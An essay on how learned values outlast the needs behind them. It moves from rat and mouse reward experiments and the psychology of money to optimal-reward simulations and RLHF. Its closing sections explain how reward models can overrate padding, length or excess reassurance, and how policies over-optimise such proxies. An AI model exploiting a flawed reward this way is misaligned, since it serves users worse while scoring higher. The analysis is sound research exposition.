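An electrode excites whatever cells and passing nerve fibres lie near its tip, so the early experiments couldn't show which cells mattered. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, avoided this problem by making only certain dopamine neurons in mice sensitive to light. Each lever press turned on a laser for five seconds. Eight mice learned to press without any food or other reward. After an hour-long session and a five-minute break, they pressed just as often for a second hour. Mice working for food would normally slow down in that time,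 although two hours is a short test.

The same mice soon cut back when each stimulation required five more presses than the last. When the requirement rose only from one press to three and then to five, the four mice in that test pressed more and got about as many stimulations as before. Rossi and colleagues suggest that mice may aim for a particular rate of stimulation. If so, the mice did have a kind of limit, because they could have taken more when each stimulation required only one press. That would limit the rate of stimulation but not the total.

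The mice also gave up almost at once when the laser stopped working, whereas animals working for food usually slow down gradually. Rossi and colleagues say that nobody has a convincing explanation for this. This abrupt stop makes it risky to assume that self-stimulation differs from ordinary rewards only in lacking satiety.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish "liking" a reward from "wanting" it, so the rats may have pressed for the current without it feeling good. "Liking" is the reaction to a reward on contact, such as the movements of an animal's mouth and face when it tastes sugar. "Wanting" is the pull of a reward, or of a cue that predicts it, and an animal shows it by approaching and searching. Burton and Balleine relate this distinction to an older one between responses that consume a reward and responses that prepare for it.

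If wanting and liking can come apart, someone could reach the limit that Epicurus saw in bodily pleasure and still go on pursuing more.

To test whether pleasure could explain the pressing, Rossi and colleagues kept the laser on for as long as a mouse held the lever down. A mouse that enjoyed the stimulation should have learned to hold on, but over six days the four mice held the lever for shorter and shorter times, while pressing it as often as before. This is some evidence against simple, immediate pleasure as the explanation, but Rossi and colleagues accept that the pleasure might have come later, or from the sudden drop when the laser went off. The neurons also help to control movement, so stimulating them may have made it harder to keep the lever down.

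Other evidence makes liking and wanting harder to separate. Keramati and Gutkin report that drugs that block the brain's opioid receptors make tasty food less pleasant to people and reduce how hard animals will work for food. Here liking and wanting seem to decrease together. The distinction is useful for describing an animal that seeks what it doesn't enjoy, but pursuit alone doesn't show that an animal doesn't enjoy what it seeks.

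In Berridge's account of wanting, as Keramati and Gutkin summarise it, an animal learns the value of a cue as if its body were in some standard state. When it meets the cue again, it multiplies that value by a factor that reflects its present state. Bodily needs therefore limit reward only through this factor. If something other than hunger kept the factor high, a full animal would still want food. Keramati and Gutkin object that this account can't explain why rats warmed up before the alcohol arrived, because their temperature was still normal then and there was nothing to multiply.

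### Stopping without being full

An animal can also lose interest in a reward that meets no bodily need. Rats will press a lever just to turn on a light, and they press less and less during a session even though they have consumed nothing. In *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) explain this by habituation, the fading of a response to something repeated. They think habituation also accounts for much of what looks like fullness. People who have stopped working for one food start again when a different one appears, and people eat more while watching television.

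The rats may also have pressed for a whole day because they habituated little to the stimulation. Very intense stimuli may cause little or no habituation, and Lloyd and colleagues argue that stimulant drugs slow it by raising dopamine. Stimulating dopamine neurons might do the same. If so, neither satiety nor habituation limited the pressing, since the current filled no bodily need and stayed rewarding when repeated.

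Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory covers only rewards with a regulated bodily quantity behind them, and that extending it to social rewards and novelty remains a challenge. (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin propose using it in robots, which would need internal quantities to regulate.)

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also raises the possibility of extending the theory to human motives beyond bodily needs. Lloyd and colleagues cite a review of experiments in which praise during a task improved performance less for people who had been praised before starting than for people who had not. The people praised earlier may have had enough praise, or they may only have got used to it, and the results fit either explanation. If it was habituation, a break or a different kind of praise should have made them respond again, even though they needed praise no more than before.

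## How a learned proxy outlasts the need behind it

A hungry animal that gets food by pressing a lever becomes more likely to press it again. Part of what it learns may be a value for the lever itself, separate from any knowledge of the food. In the simplest model of this, each press moves the lever's stored value, V, part of the way towards the reward that the press brought:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

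Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of each step. Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry animal, the learning rate is 0.5 and V starts at 0. The first press raises V to 0.5, the second to 0.75, and the fifth to about 0.97.

If the animal then eats its fill somewhere else, a pellet is worth nothing to it for the moment, but V is still 0.97, because hunger affects V only through the rewards the animal has already had. V changes only with new experience. If the full animal presses the lever, eats the pellet and gets a reward of 0, V drops to about 0.48, and after five such presses it is about 0.03.

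A cue that never produces food itself can gain value in the same way. Suppose a click always sounds just before the lever appears. The animal can learn a value for the click by using the lever's stored value in place of r, so one pairing brings the click to about 0.48 and further pairings bring it close to 0.97. The first worthless pellet halves the lever's value, but the click was updated before that, when the lever was still worth 0.97, so the click starts to lose value only on the next trial. The more steps there are between a cue and the food, the longer the cue stays attractive after the need has gone.

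Another kind of learner remembers that pressing the lever brings a pellet, and works out the value of pressing each time it chooses. It bases this on what a pellet is worth now, which is 1 when the learner is hungry and 0 when it is full. It can therefore stop pressing when full, even if it has never tried the lever in that state. Researchers call this learner model-based and the one with the stored value model-free.

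A stored value that doesn't track an animal's current need can be too low as well as too high, so the animal may want something too little rather than too much. An animal that was full when it first encountered the lever would have a V near 0 and might ignore the lever later when it was starving.

### Making the food worthless

Experimenters find out which kind of learner a rat is by changing what the food is worth to it while keeping it away from the lever, a method called outcome devaluation. In the classic version, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and got another kind free. The experimenters then put each rat off one of the two foods by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats could press the lever again, but no food came, those that had gone off the earned food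 pressed less than those that had gone off the free food. Both groups had the same history with the lever, so a stored value for the lever can't explain the difference. The rats must have remembered which food it produced.

The test has to take place without food, because rats that received pellets could learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Illness itself might also put a rat off pressing. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* controls for this by giving each rat both treatments in five two-day cycles. On one day the rat has either pellets or a vanilla-flavoured sugar solution for 15 minutes, followed by lithium chloride, which makes it ill. On the other day it has the other food, followed by harmless salt water. All the rats are therefore made ill equally often, and only the food paired with illness differs.

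Adams reported in 1982 that practice changed the result. Rats that had earned food with 100 lever presses pressed less once they no longer liked the food, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked it. The usual interpretation is that long practice turns an action aimed at food into a habit, which the sight of the lever triggers regardless of what the food is now worth to the rat.

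*Stimulus control of habits* reports a later experiment that also includes the correction. Rats learned which of two levers to press for sucrose pellets when each of two signals came on, and some were then put off the pellets with lithium chloride. When no pellets were available, these rats still pressed the correct lever as much as the other rats did. When the pellets returned, they pressed less than the others. Their behaviour matches the stored-value learner at both stages.

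Long practice seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for this effect. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for alcohol less if they had just been given alcohol than if they had just been given sucrose, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. Over time, some rats became less sensitive to this devaluation and others became more sensitive. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* found that rats working for sucrose gradually stopped adjusting to fullness while rats working for grain pellets did not, though each group had only five rats. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes learning in which rats ignore devaluation from the start.

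### Rats that know what the lever does

An animal that remembers what an action produces can still rely on an outdated value for that outcome. Burton and Balleine describe rats that learned to press a lever for food when hungry and then had plenty to eat before a test. They pressed less only after they had eaten that particular food while full. Likewise, rats that had learned when full did not press more when hungry until they had tried the food in that state. These rats know which food the lever brings, but they seem to rely on a stored value for it that a change in need doesn't update until they eat the food in the new state.

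Burton and Balleine report that responses to cues, by contrast, generally shift with the state of the body, without the animal having to taste the reward again, and that habits do too. For example, a cue that a rat learned to connect with salty water when it was thirsty can motivate it later when it is short of salt. A full rat may therefore press a familiar lever less simply because it isn't hungry, even if it hasn't learned that the pellets are now less appealing. The formula for V leaves this out, so it exaggerates how independent an animal's learned values are of its needs.

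The evidence from people is weaker, although *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* (Zhang, Lakens and IJsselsteijn, 2021) treats it as established in both animals and humans that heavily practised responses persist when the reward no longer matters. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had practised pressing a button for a snack for three days kept pressing after eating their fill of it, while people who had practised for one day cut back. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five attempts to produce such habits through extra practice, and all five failed. A few days in a laboratory may be too short to build a habit like those people acquire over years, or people may just be good at keeping track of what they want. Either way, the rat experiments aren't enough to explain why a rich person wants more money.

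### Why money seldom loses its value

A token that bought only food would be useless to a person who had just eaten, so its stored value could fall. Money buys food, warmth, medicine, entertainment and much else. Lea and Webley (2006) recount in *Money as tool, money as drug* that the behaviourist B. F. Skinner called it a generalised reinforcer. He argued that something paired with many different rewards keeps its power whichever of them a person lacks.

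Money is useful more often than a food token because it can meet many different needs. Suppose a person has ten needs, and each is unmet a fifth of the time, independently of the rest. A food token is useful a fifth of the time. Money is useful about 89 per cent of the time, because all ten needs are met at once only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). The person therefore seldom has the experience that would lower money's stored value.

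This explains why money stays attractive, but not why anyone would want an unlimited amount. A person could correctly value money as something nearly always useful and still reach a point where they have enough. To want it without limit, they must also misjudge how much is worth having.

Ordinary learning can produce that mistake. Suppose 2 units of money would cover everything a person has a use for, so that the true value of x units is min(x, 2). While the person is poor and never has more than 2 units, each unit brings 1 unit of value. The rule "a unit of money is worth 1" fits this experience, but it puts the value of 10 units at 10, when their true value is 2. The person's experience was accurate but never reached the point where more money stops helping, and the simplest rule that fits it has no such point. Getting rich would correct the rule only if the person noticed that the extra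 money brought nothing.

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill described this result in *Utilitarianism*. He says that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", but people come to want it for its own sake because they associate it with the things it buys. He adds that the desire to possess money can keep growing while the desires it might satisfy fade. On Mill's account, the ends of people who treat money as an end have really changed, whereas Aristotle thought such people had confused it with a means.

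Mill didn't think this was always bad. He brought up money to support his claim that people also value virtue at first as a means to happiness and later for itself. Someone may start telling the truth to protect their reputation and end up caring about honesty even when nobody would find out. If Mill is right, the process that produces misers also produces some of the motives people most admire, and a motive that has outlived its original purpose may be worth keeping.

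In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for motives that grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. One of his examples was a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living, became a wealthy banker and still longed for the sea. Lea and Webley see money as another good example. But the concept doesn't explain why a motive persists. The sailor may have enjoyed the wind and the company from his first voyage, in which case his longing always had a reward of its own.

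### Money as tool and as drug

Lea and Webley contrast two explanations of why people want money. One is that money is a tool, which people want only for what it gets them. The other is that money also acts like a drug, setting off responses that evolved for something else, as saccharin does. They think money is both a tool and a drug, and suggest that its drug-like effect draws on human instincts to trade and to play with objects.

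They note that people often respond to the face value of a sum even when inflation has changed what it buys, and that children overestimate the size of coins. Young adults in Britain thought it wrong to give their mothers money, although it should be the ideal gift because the recipient can choose anything. In a brain-imaging study by McClure and colleagues, the promise of immediate money, in the form of bookshop tokens, activated areas associated with immediate reward, even though the goods would arrive days later.

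These findings make it hard to believe that people value money only for what it can buy, but most of the findings have little to do with wanting money without limit. Someone can think cash is a cold present for a parent and still feel they have enough money. Lea and Webley come closest to addressing unlimited wanting when they discuss misers, whom they distinguish from people who save for emergencies or to invest. But some clinical work connects miserliness with obsessive-compulsive disorder, so misers may be a poor guide to why most people want more money.

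A currency collapse is something like a devaluation experiment on money. Lea and Webley report that people lose interest in a currency very quickly when it stops buying things, and that in countries with high inflation they turn to dollars. A few keep old notes for no good reason, but most people behave like Adams and Dickinson's rats, which stopped working for a food they no longer wanted. This is good evidence that most people keep track of what a particular currency will buy, but it doesn't show whether they would notice if there was nothing left they wanted to buy.

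### What the critics put in its place

Some commentators on Lea and Webley thought that the lack of a limit was inherited. Ascoli and McCabe argued that food and chances to trade were scarce for most of human evolution, so it was advantageous to keep seeking them whenever possible. They cited brain scans of people who had skipped one or two meals, which showed activity in the dopamine system like that of addicts waiting for a drug. After a 36-hour fast, by contrast, the hypothalamus became more active. On this view, the urge to seek food or money never had a limit for learning to remove. Past scarcity would explain such an urge, but the scans don't show that it continues after eating.

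Booth and Bouissac, in separate commentaries, proposed a hoarding instinct instead. Many animals store far more food than they need, and laboratory rats will hoard blocks of wood. Bouissac cited patients who began collecting compulsively after damage to part of the frontal lobes, which suggests that a healthy brain suppresses a general urge to collect. A hoarding instinct could explain why a miser never stops collecting, but not why he collects banknotes rather than pebbles. He would still have to learn which objects are valuable.

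Ainslie argued that people would soon tire of pleasant feelings they could call up at will, so they tie these feelings to events that are rare and hard to bring about. He saw making money as a good prize of this kind because so many people compete for it. He noted that an income can become so predictable that it no longer feels like a prize, though it buys as much as before. A stored value wouldn't fade this way, because regular payments would keep confirming it. If Ainslie is right, people chase more money because the excitement of the last gain has worn off, so his account is close to theories in which success raises people's standards.

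Kemp and Grace suggested that fear might keep people working for money. They cited a 1953 experiment in which dogs learned to jump over a hurdle to avoid an electric shock. The dogs kept jumping vigorously long after the experimenters turned off the shocks, because a dog that always jumps in time never finds out that the shocks have stopped. Likewise, a person who works every weekend to avoid poverty may never learn that they would have been fine without the extra money.

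Kemp and Grace also looked for signs that people overvalue things that resemble money. In a British study, people were willing to pay about £23 for 100 air miles worth roughly £7 to £12. In New Zealand, the median offer for 1,000 frequent-flyer points was NZ$50, although the points were worth NZ$12.50 based on the price of a cheap ticket. Kemp and Grace took this as support for the drug theory, because air miles look like money but buy much less. But people may have misjudged the price of flights, and overpaying for 100 miles doesn't show that they would keep wanting more.

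### Insurance and status

People also have sensible reasons to keep wanting money. A large reserve protects against illness, unemployment and a long old age. More savings always remove some further risk, but soon very little. If someone without savings has a 50 per cent chance of being ruined at some point, and each year's worth of savings halves the remaining risk, an eleventh year's worth removes only about 0.02 percentage points, which hardly justifies another year in a job they hate. Insurance therefore explains why people save well beyond their present needs, but it doesn't explain well why a rich person would give up health and friendships for more money.

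Competition for status can explain much larger sacrifices. Jorion, another of the commentators, described someone who buys a television for 7,000 because the neighbours have one that cost 5,000. The buyer wants to impress the neighbours, so what counts as enough rises whenever they buy a better one. Kniffin cited work by Robert Frank on companies where people work closely together. The best performers there earned less than their output would predict, and the worst earned more. Frank interpreted this as the best performers giving up pay for high standing among their colleagues, a trade that people who wanted money for its own sake would be unlikely to make.

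Lea and Webley replied that money and status have often been separate. In Polynesia, for example, chiefs controlled land and its products, and cash mattered little until recently. This is a fair objection to the idea that the desire for money began as a desire for status, but it doesn't show that people in rich societies today want money for reasons other than status.

The three explanations predict different behaviour if circumstances change. People who want security should pursue money less once they have a guaranteed lifetime income that covers every emergency. People who want status should pursue it less if nobody can find out how much they have. If the desire rests on a value that money acquired long ago, neither change should make much difference at first. A miser who lives in poverty and hides his fortune doesn't seem to want status, and if the fortune is large, he has more insurance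 than he could ever use. But he might be terrified of poverty in a way that no guarantee would calm, so even his case doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Security and status are probably enough to explain why most people want more money. The learned value of money may add to both motives, but it is needed to explain only the people who keep accumulating money when they are already secure and no one is watching. The evidence about these people is limited.

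### What has to protect a stored value

In the lever example, five worthless presses removed almost all of V. A proxy can outlast a need for long only if it keeps bringing reward or something prevents the experience that would correct it.

Reward can continue because the proxy is pleasant in itself, as the sea may have been for Allport's sailor, or because it serves some other need, as money nearly always does. Correction can fail because the learner's own behavior prevents it. The dogs jumped too early to discover that the shocks had stopped, and a miser who never spends can't discover that his last thousand coins would buy nothing he wants. Correction also fails if learning stops, because even an unwanted pellet then can't change V.

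These conditions explain why a learner might keep pursuing something it no longer needs, but they don't make the pursuit open-ended. The lever's stored value never rises above 1, and a full rat that presses out of habit may still stop after a few minutes. The pursuit becomes open-ended only if the learner also applies a rule beyond the range where it learned that rule, like the person who had never owned more than 2 units of money.

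A reward model for an AI assistant could make the same mistake about length. Suppose the shorter answer in its training comparisons usually left out something the user needed, so raters preferred the longer one. "Longer is better" would fit those comparisons well. If raters never compared a complete answer with a padded version of it, the data wouldn't show where the rule stops being true, and the score could keep rising with every paragraph added to an already complete answer.

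## Why signals that help learning keep raising the standard

Some learners do better when their reward never keeps them satisfied for long. An animal or a machine might therefore have a restless drive because restlessness was useful, even if it learned everything correctly. In other cases, when a proxy outlasts the need behind it, the reason is usually that something went wrong with correction.

### The best reward for a limited learner

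Suppose a designer wants a simulated animal to eat as many meals as possible. The obvious reward is 1 for each meal and 0 otherwise. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked whether some other reward would lead to more meals. They separated the designer's measure of success, which they called fitness, from the reward the agent learns from. The optimal reward is then

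$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\,[F(h)]$$

Here r is a candidate reward function, h is the life history of an agent that learns from r in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. To solve this optimal reward problem, the designer tries many reward functions and keeps the one whose learners have the highest average fitness. The plain meal reward is among the candidates, so the chosen function can't produce lower average fitness than the meal reward does.

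In one simulation, food lies in one corner of a small grid and water in another. Only eating adds to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and thirst returns about ten steps after a drink. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one penalised a hungry agent more if it was also thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Some others made relief from thirst so valuable that the agent drank often and ate too little.

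A second simulation produced a reward that the agent could never fully satisfy. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues placed a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The bird could see a worm only from the same square, and it couldn't remember which corridors it had just checked.

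With a reward of 1 per worm, the bird ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. Its model of the world kept predicting food where it had found food before, so it got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward led to about 409. It gave a small weight to eating and a much larger one to the bonus

$$1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action it took one step ago earns no bonus, one it took two steps ago earns 0.5, and one it took ten steps ago earns 0.9. Whatever the bird has just done loses its attraction and then slowly regains it, so the bird explores for its whole life.

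Real animals also explore without obvious benefit. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that hungry rats sometimes prefer exploring an unfamiliar space to eating, and that monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Unlike a cue that predicts food, the chance to explore stays attractive even if food never follows it. Evolution therefore seems to have made exploration rewarding from the start, so it is probably not a learned proxy like the lever.

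How much a restless reward helps depends on what the learner lacks. In a version where the bird could see the worm, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead it planned. For a bird that didn't plan at all, no reward made any difference. For one that planned eight steps ahead, the plain worm reward was already the best possible. In between, the exploration bonus helped, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. When the worm was hidden, a bird that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate about 55 per cent more than one with the bonus. The bonus was a substitute for foresight and memory. (Whether a system still needs such a drive once it has finished learning is a separate matter.)

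In these simulations, the good had no limit, because every worm counted towards fitness. The simulations show that the most useful reward can differ from the good it serves, but they don't show that an unlimited reward is best when the good is limited. If the bird needed only ten worms a day, the best bonus might disappear after the tenth.

### Habituation and comparison

People get used to improvements in their lives, and they compare what they have with what they hope for. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the optimal reward problem to ask whether these habits might help a learner. They gave simulated agents the reward

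$$f = w_1\, r + w_2\,\big(r - Q(s,a)\big) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

The first term is the ordinary reward r for the task. The second compares r with Q(s,a), the agent's current estimate of the long-run value of taking action a in situation s. As experience raises this estimate, the same r makes the second term smaller, which is a simple form of habituation. The third compares r with an aspiration level, ρ, that the designer sets. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ control how much each term counts.

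The agents moved around a 7 × 7 grid with walls and a few harmful squares, and earned 1 for every step they spent on the food. In one version the food stayed put for a lifetime of 2,500 steps. In another it moved every 1,250 steps during a lifetime of 5,000. These were the average totals of food reward for the best agent of each kind:

| Terms in the agent's reward | Food stays put | Food moves |
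|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Expectation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Comparing reward with an aspiration level helps an agent find food in a row of four squares. The agent starts on the first square, the food is on the fourth, and the aspiration level is 0.95. Every square starts with a value of 0. The first square has no food, so the agent gets −0.95 there and the square's value drops below 0. The next square still has a value of 0, so the agent moves on. This repeats at each empty square until the agent reaches the food, where it gets 0.05 a step and stays. An agent with only the task reward gets 0 on every empty square, so it has no reason to go forward rather than back.

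When the food moves, an agent that valued the old spot highly takes longer to leave it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of the food square approaches 100 for an agent with only the task reward, 5 for an agent that compares, and about 1.04 for one that also habituates. The first agent lingers where the food used to be because it needs many steps without food to bring its estimate down. The stored value of the lever outlasted hunger in the same way. In the food example, the terms that make an agent hard to satisfy also help it abandon a proxy that no longer works.

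The advantage depends on a well-chosen aspiration level. If ρ is −0.1, an empty square brings a reward of 0.1, and the agent will probably never find the food. A level that is too high can also do harm. In a larger grid, where the agent jumped to a new place each time it reached the food, it earned 103 with comparison alone and 130 with comparison and habituation. In a simplified version, the agent always returned to its starting area after eating. It had visited that area so often that the area's value had become very negative, so it began to avoid the food. Lowering the aspiration level by a tenth halfway through the agent's life improved its results.

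Dubey and colleagues searched for the best aspiration level in each environment, which gave the comparing agents an extra setting to tune. An animal would have to find a suitable level for itself, and the researchers leave open how it could.

Other ways of exploring can also work better. In a further test, agents chose repeatedly among ten options with random rewards, the best of which gave an average reward of 1. Over 5,000 choices, an agent with a fixed aspiration level earned 4,649 and one with only the task reward earned 4,384. An agent using a standard method that favours options with uncertain rewards earned 4,876. This method favours an option less as evidence about it accumulates, so the agent explores well without a rising standard.

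When the ten options were nearly equal, comparison lowered the reward the agents received without improving their choices. When the payoffs drifted continually, the best aspiration level started at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 at every step, reaching 11.5 after 2,000 steps. By then, even the best of ten such options would typically pay only about 7. The agent earned more than its rivals, but the gap between its payoffs and its aspiration level kept growing.

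### Whether a dissatisfied agent keeps seeking more

Dubey and colleagues describe such agents as less happy, but they assume for the sake of argument that an agent's happiness at each moment is the value of f. Under that assumption, subtracting an aspiration level from every reward lowers happiness almost by definition.

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead equate happiness with prediction error, or how much better things turn out than the agent expected. They set aside whether an agent experiences anything. On their definition, an agent that knows its world perfectly has an average happiness of zero, however much reward it collects. They compared this definition with happiness ratings from more than 18,000 people who played a gambling game on their phones. Prediction errors fitted the ratings about as well as total reward did,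 so they couldn't tell from the data which account was better.

An agent can also stop searching even when f is low. In the ten-option test, the successful agent with a fixed aspiration level had it set at 3.5, although the best option gave an average reward of only 1. The agent still settled on that option, which fell short by about 2.5 each time, because every other option fell short by more. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which long-run behaviour is best, but it does change how an agent explores before finding that behaviour.

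So the fixed aspiration level leaves an agent permanently "dissatisfied" without giving it an open-ended drive. The bird's bonus, by contrast, depends on what the bird has done recently, so the best action keeps changing and the bird never settles on one.

### Curiosity as a reward

Designers can also reward an agent directly for learning. An early idea was to give it a bonus wherever it predicts badly, since it has yet to understand those places. But some things can't be predicted, so an agent that gets a bonus for error could watch a screen of random static forever, because its predictions never improve.

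Rewarding improvement avoids this trap, as Gershman (2025) explains in *Subjective functions* when reviewing work by Oudeyer and colleagues. Suppose an agent's error on a puzzle falls from 8 to 5 and then to 3, while its error on the static stays at 9. A bonus for error is always larger for the static. With a bonus for improvement, the agent gets 3 and then 2 for the puzzle, and nothing for the static. Once the agent has mastered the puzzle, its error stops falling and it gets no more bonus for the puzzle either.

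This kind of curiosity is limited for each thing the agent learns about, but it can lead the agent away from the designer's goal. Dubey and colleagues point out that a curious agent may spend too long learning to control parts of its environment that don't matter. They see comparison as a useful complement to curiosity because it directs exploration towards reward.

### Goals that lose their pull once learned

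Gershman applies a similar idea to how an agent chooses its goals. An agent that gets a reward for reaching the end of a maze, and can choose to stay there, will stay and keep collecting it. People usually go and do something else. Gershman therefore suggests that an agent should choose goals by the prediction errors it expects them to bring. For a given goal, the prediction error at each step is

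$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

where R is the reward and V̂(s) is the agent's estimate of the value of its situation s. When the agent adds up these errors, with later ones discounted, every estimate after the first cancels, as the drive levels did in the model of hunger. This leaves

$$U = V - \hat V$$

V is the true value of pursuing the goal from the agent's current state, and V̂ is the agent's estimate of V. The derivation holds V̂ fixed. U is the expected prediction error.

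Suppose a goal has a true value of 10 and the agent estimates it at 4. The agent's attraction to the goal is the difference, 6. A second goal has a true value of 7 and an estimate of 5, so the attraction is 2. The agent pursues the first goal until its estimate reaches 10 and the attraction falls to 0. It then turns to the second, even though the first is still worth more. If the agent estimated a goal at 12 when its true value was 10, the attraction would be −2 and the agent would stay away.

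Each goal here stops attracting the agent once the agent has fully learned it. The drive is still open-ended as long as the agent can keep finding new goals that are worth more than it expects. In a small world that never changed, the agent would eventually learn everything, and nothing would attract it.

Gershman also considers a mixed rule, which gives a weight of α to value and the rest to expected prediction error:

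$$\alpha V + (1-\alpha)\,U = V - (1-\alpha)\hat V$$

When α is 0.2, a fully learned goal worth 10 still has an attraction of 2, and one worth 7 has an attraction of 1.4. This agent explores while there is much to learn and later settles on the best goal it knows.

The rule might also protect against a kind of cheating. An agent that can choose its own rewards could decide to find everything rewarding. But it would soon predict that reward, and the prediction error would return to 0. Gershman argues that an agent wouldn't gain by learning slowly to prolong the errors, because it would lose value by doing so.

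All of this is still theory. An agent can't look up the true value of a goal, so it would have to predict which goals will turn out better than it expects. Gershman says that the approach isn't yet a practical algorithm and that its performance with very large numbers of goals is unknown.

The psychological evidence he cites fits the theory but doesn't test it closely. In a 1978 study, lottery winners were not generally happier than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events. In other studies, people preferred payments that rose over time, even when the total was lower. Ainslie's example of an income that stops feeling like a prize once it is predictable also fits. But people can get used to something without seeking more of it. A lottery winner whose pleasure has faded might buy a bigger house or might carry on as before.

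### The moving average in language-model training

When a language model learns by comparing each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, that standard also rises as the model improves. If four answers score 3, 4, 4 and 9 early in training, the average is 5 and the best answer gets +4. Later, when all four score 9, each gets 0. Training now makes an answer that scores 8 among several 9s less likely, although an 8 would have got +3 against the earlier average of 5.

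This resembles Gershman's rule. The group's average estimates how well the current policy does on that prompt, and each answer is scored only by how far it lands above or below that estimate. Gershman makes the connection formally. An action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average, equals the expected prediction error for that one step.

But Gershman's agent uses the gap to choose its next goal. In language-model training, the program calculates the gap after the model has finished its answers and uses it to adjust the weights. The model's input doesn't normally include the average, or any sign that a 9 used to earn +4 and now earns nothing. The program stops calculating the average when training ends.

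The average also has little influence on where training leads, because subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Without this subtraction, developers would need many more answers to get a clear signal, but that signal would favour the same answers. This moving standard therefore can't by itself give a policy an open-ended drive.

If developers put a model's previous score in its prompt and rewarded it only for beating that score, training would favour answers that improve on the last result, and the model would learn the rising standard as part of its task. With ordinary group scoring, by contrast, what the model comes to pursue depends on which answers get higher scores and what it learns from producing them.

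## What reward-based training leaves in an AI system

In a hypothetical case, people ask an assistant about a worrying but harmless symptom. Each answer contains zero, one or two reassuring sentences. One reassurance helps a frightened person take in the advice, and a second helps about as much again. Raters compare these answers in pairs, and developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices.

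Suppose raters prefer one reassurance to none 73 per cent of the time, two to one 73 per cent of the time, and two to none 88 per cent of the time. A score equal to the number of reassurances, x, fits these choices perfectly, and so does min(x, 2), which stops rising at two. An answer with ten reassurances scores 10 under the first rule and 2 under the second, and nothing in the data favours either rule. The answer's real usefulness is at most 2, and may be much lower if the advice is hard to find.

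Developers normally test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of its training. That wouldn't help here, because the answers in those comparisons would also contain no more than two reassurances. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made and still be badly wrong about the answers a policy learns to write. Training steers the policy towards high-scoring answers, and the reward model overrates some of the highest-scoring ones.

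A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how the steering works. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, apply it to language models. After a small training step, the average amount of some feature in the policy's answers changes by roughly

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)$$

Here f is the amount of the feature, r is the score, η is the step size, and the covariance measures how much f and r rise together among answers to the same prompt. Suppose four answers contain 1, 2, 2 and 3 reassurances. The covariance is 0.5 with the counting rule and 0.25 with min(x, 2), so both rules make the policy more reassuring. Once every answer has at least two reassurances, min(x, 2) gives them all the same score, so the covariance is 0 and training stops making the policy more reassuring.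 With the counting rule, the covariance stays positive and the policy keeps getting more reassuring as long as the answers differ in how many reassurances they contain.

Real reward models are often more subtle than the counting rule. Wang and colleagues deleted formatting from 18,537 answers and measured how much the reward model's score fell. Deleting headings and bold text lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028, and deleting both lowered it by 0.485. Headings and bold text therefore added about 0.46 to the score of an answer without lists but only 0.17 to one with them, so this model rewarded further formatting less when an answer already had some.

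For two groups of training runs, the researchers edited the reward models to score closing summaries higher and headings lower. They didn't intend to change how the reward models scored length, but answers grew until 48 per cent of them in one group and 30 per cent in the other hit the length limit.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further effort to raise a proxy score makes the true result worse. The classic measurements are in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimised for the proxy score using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest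 proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

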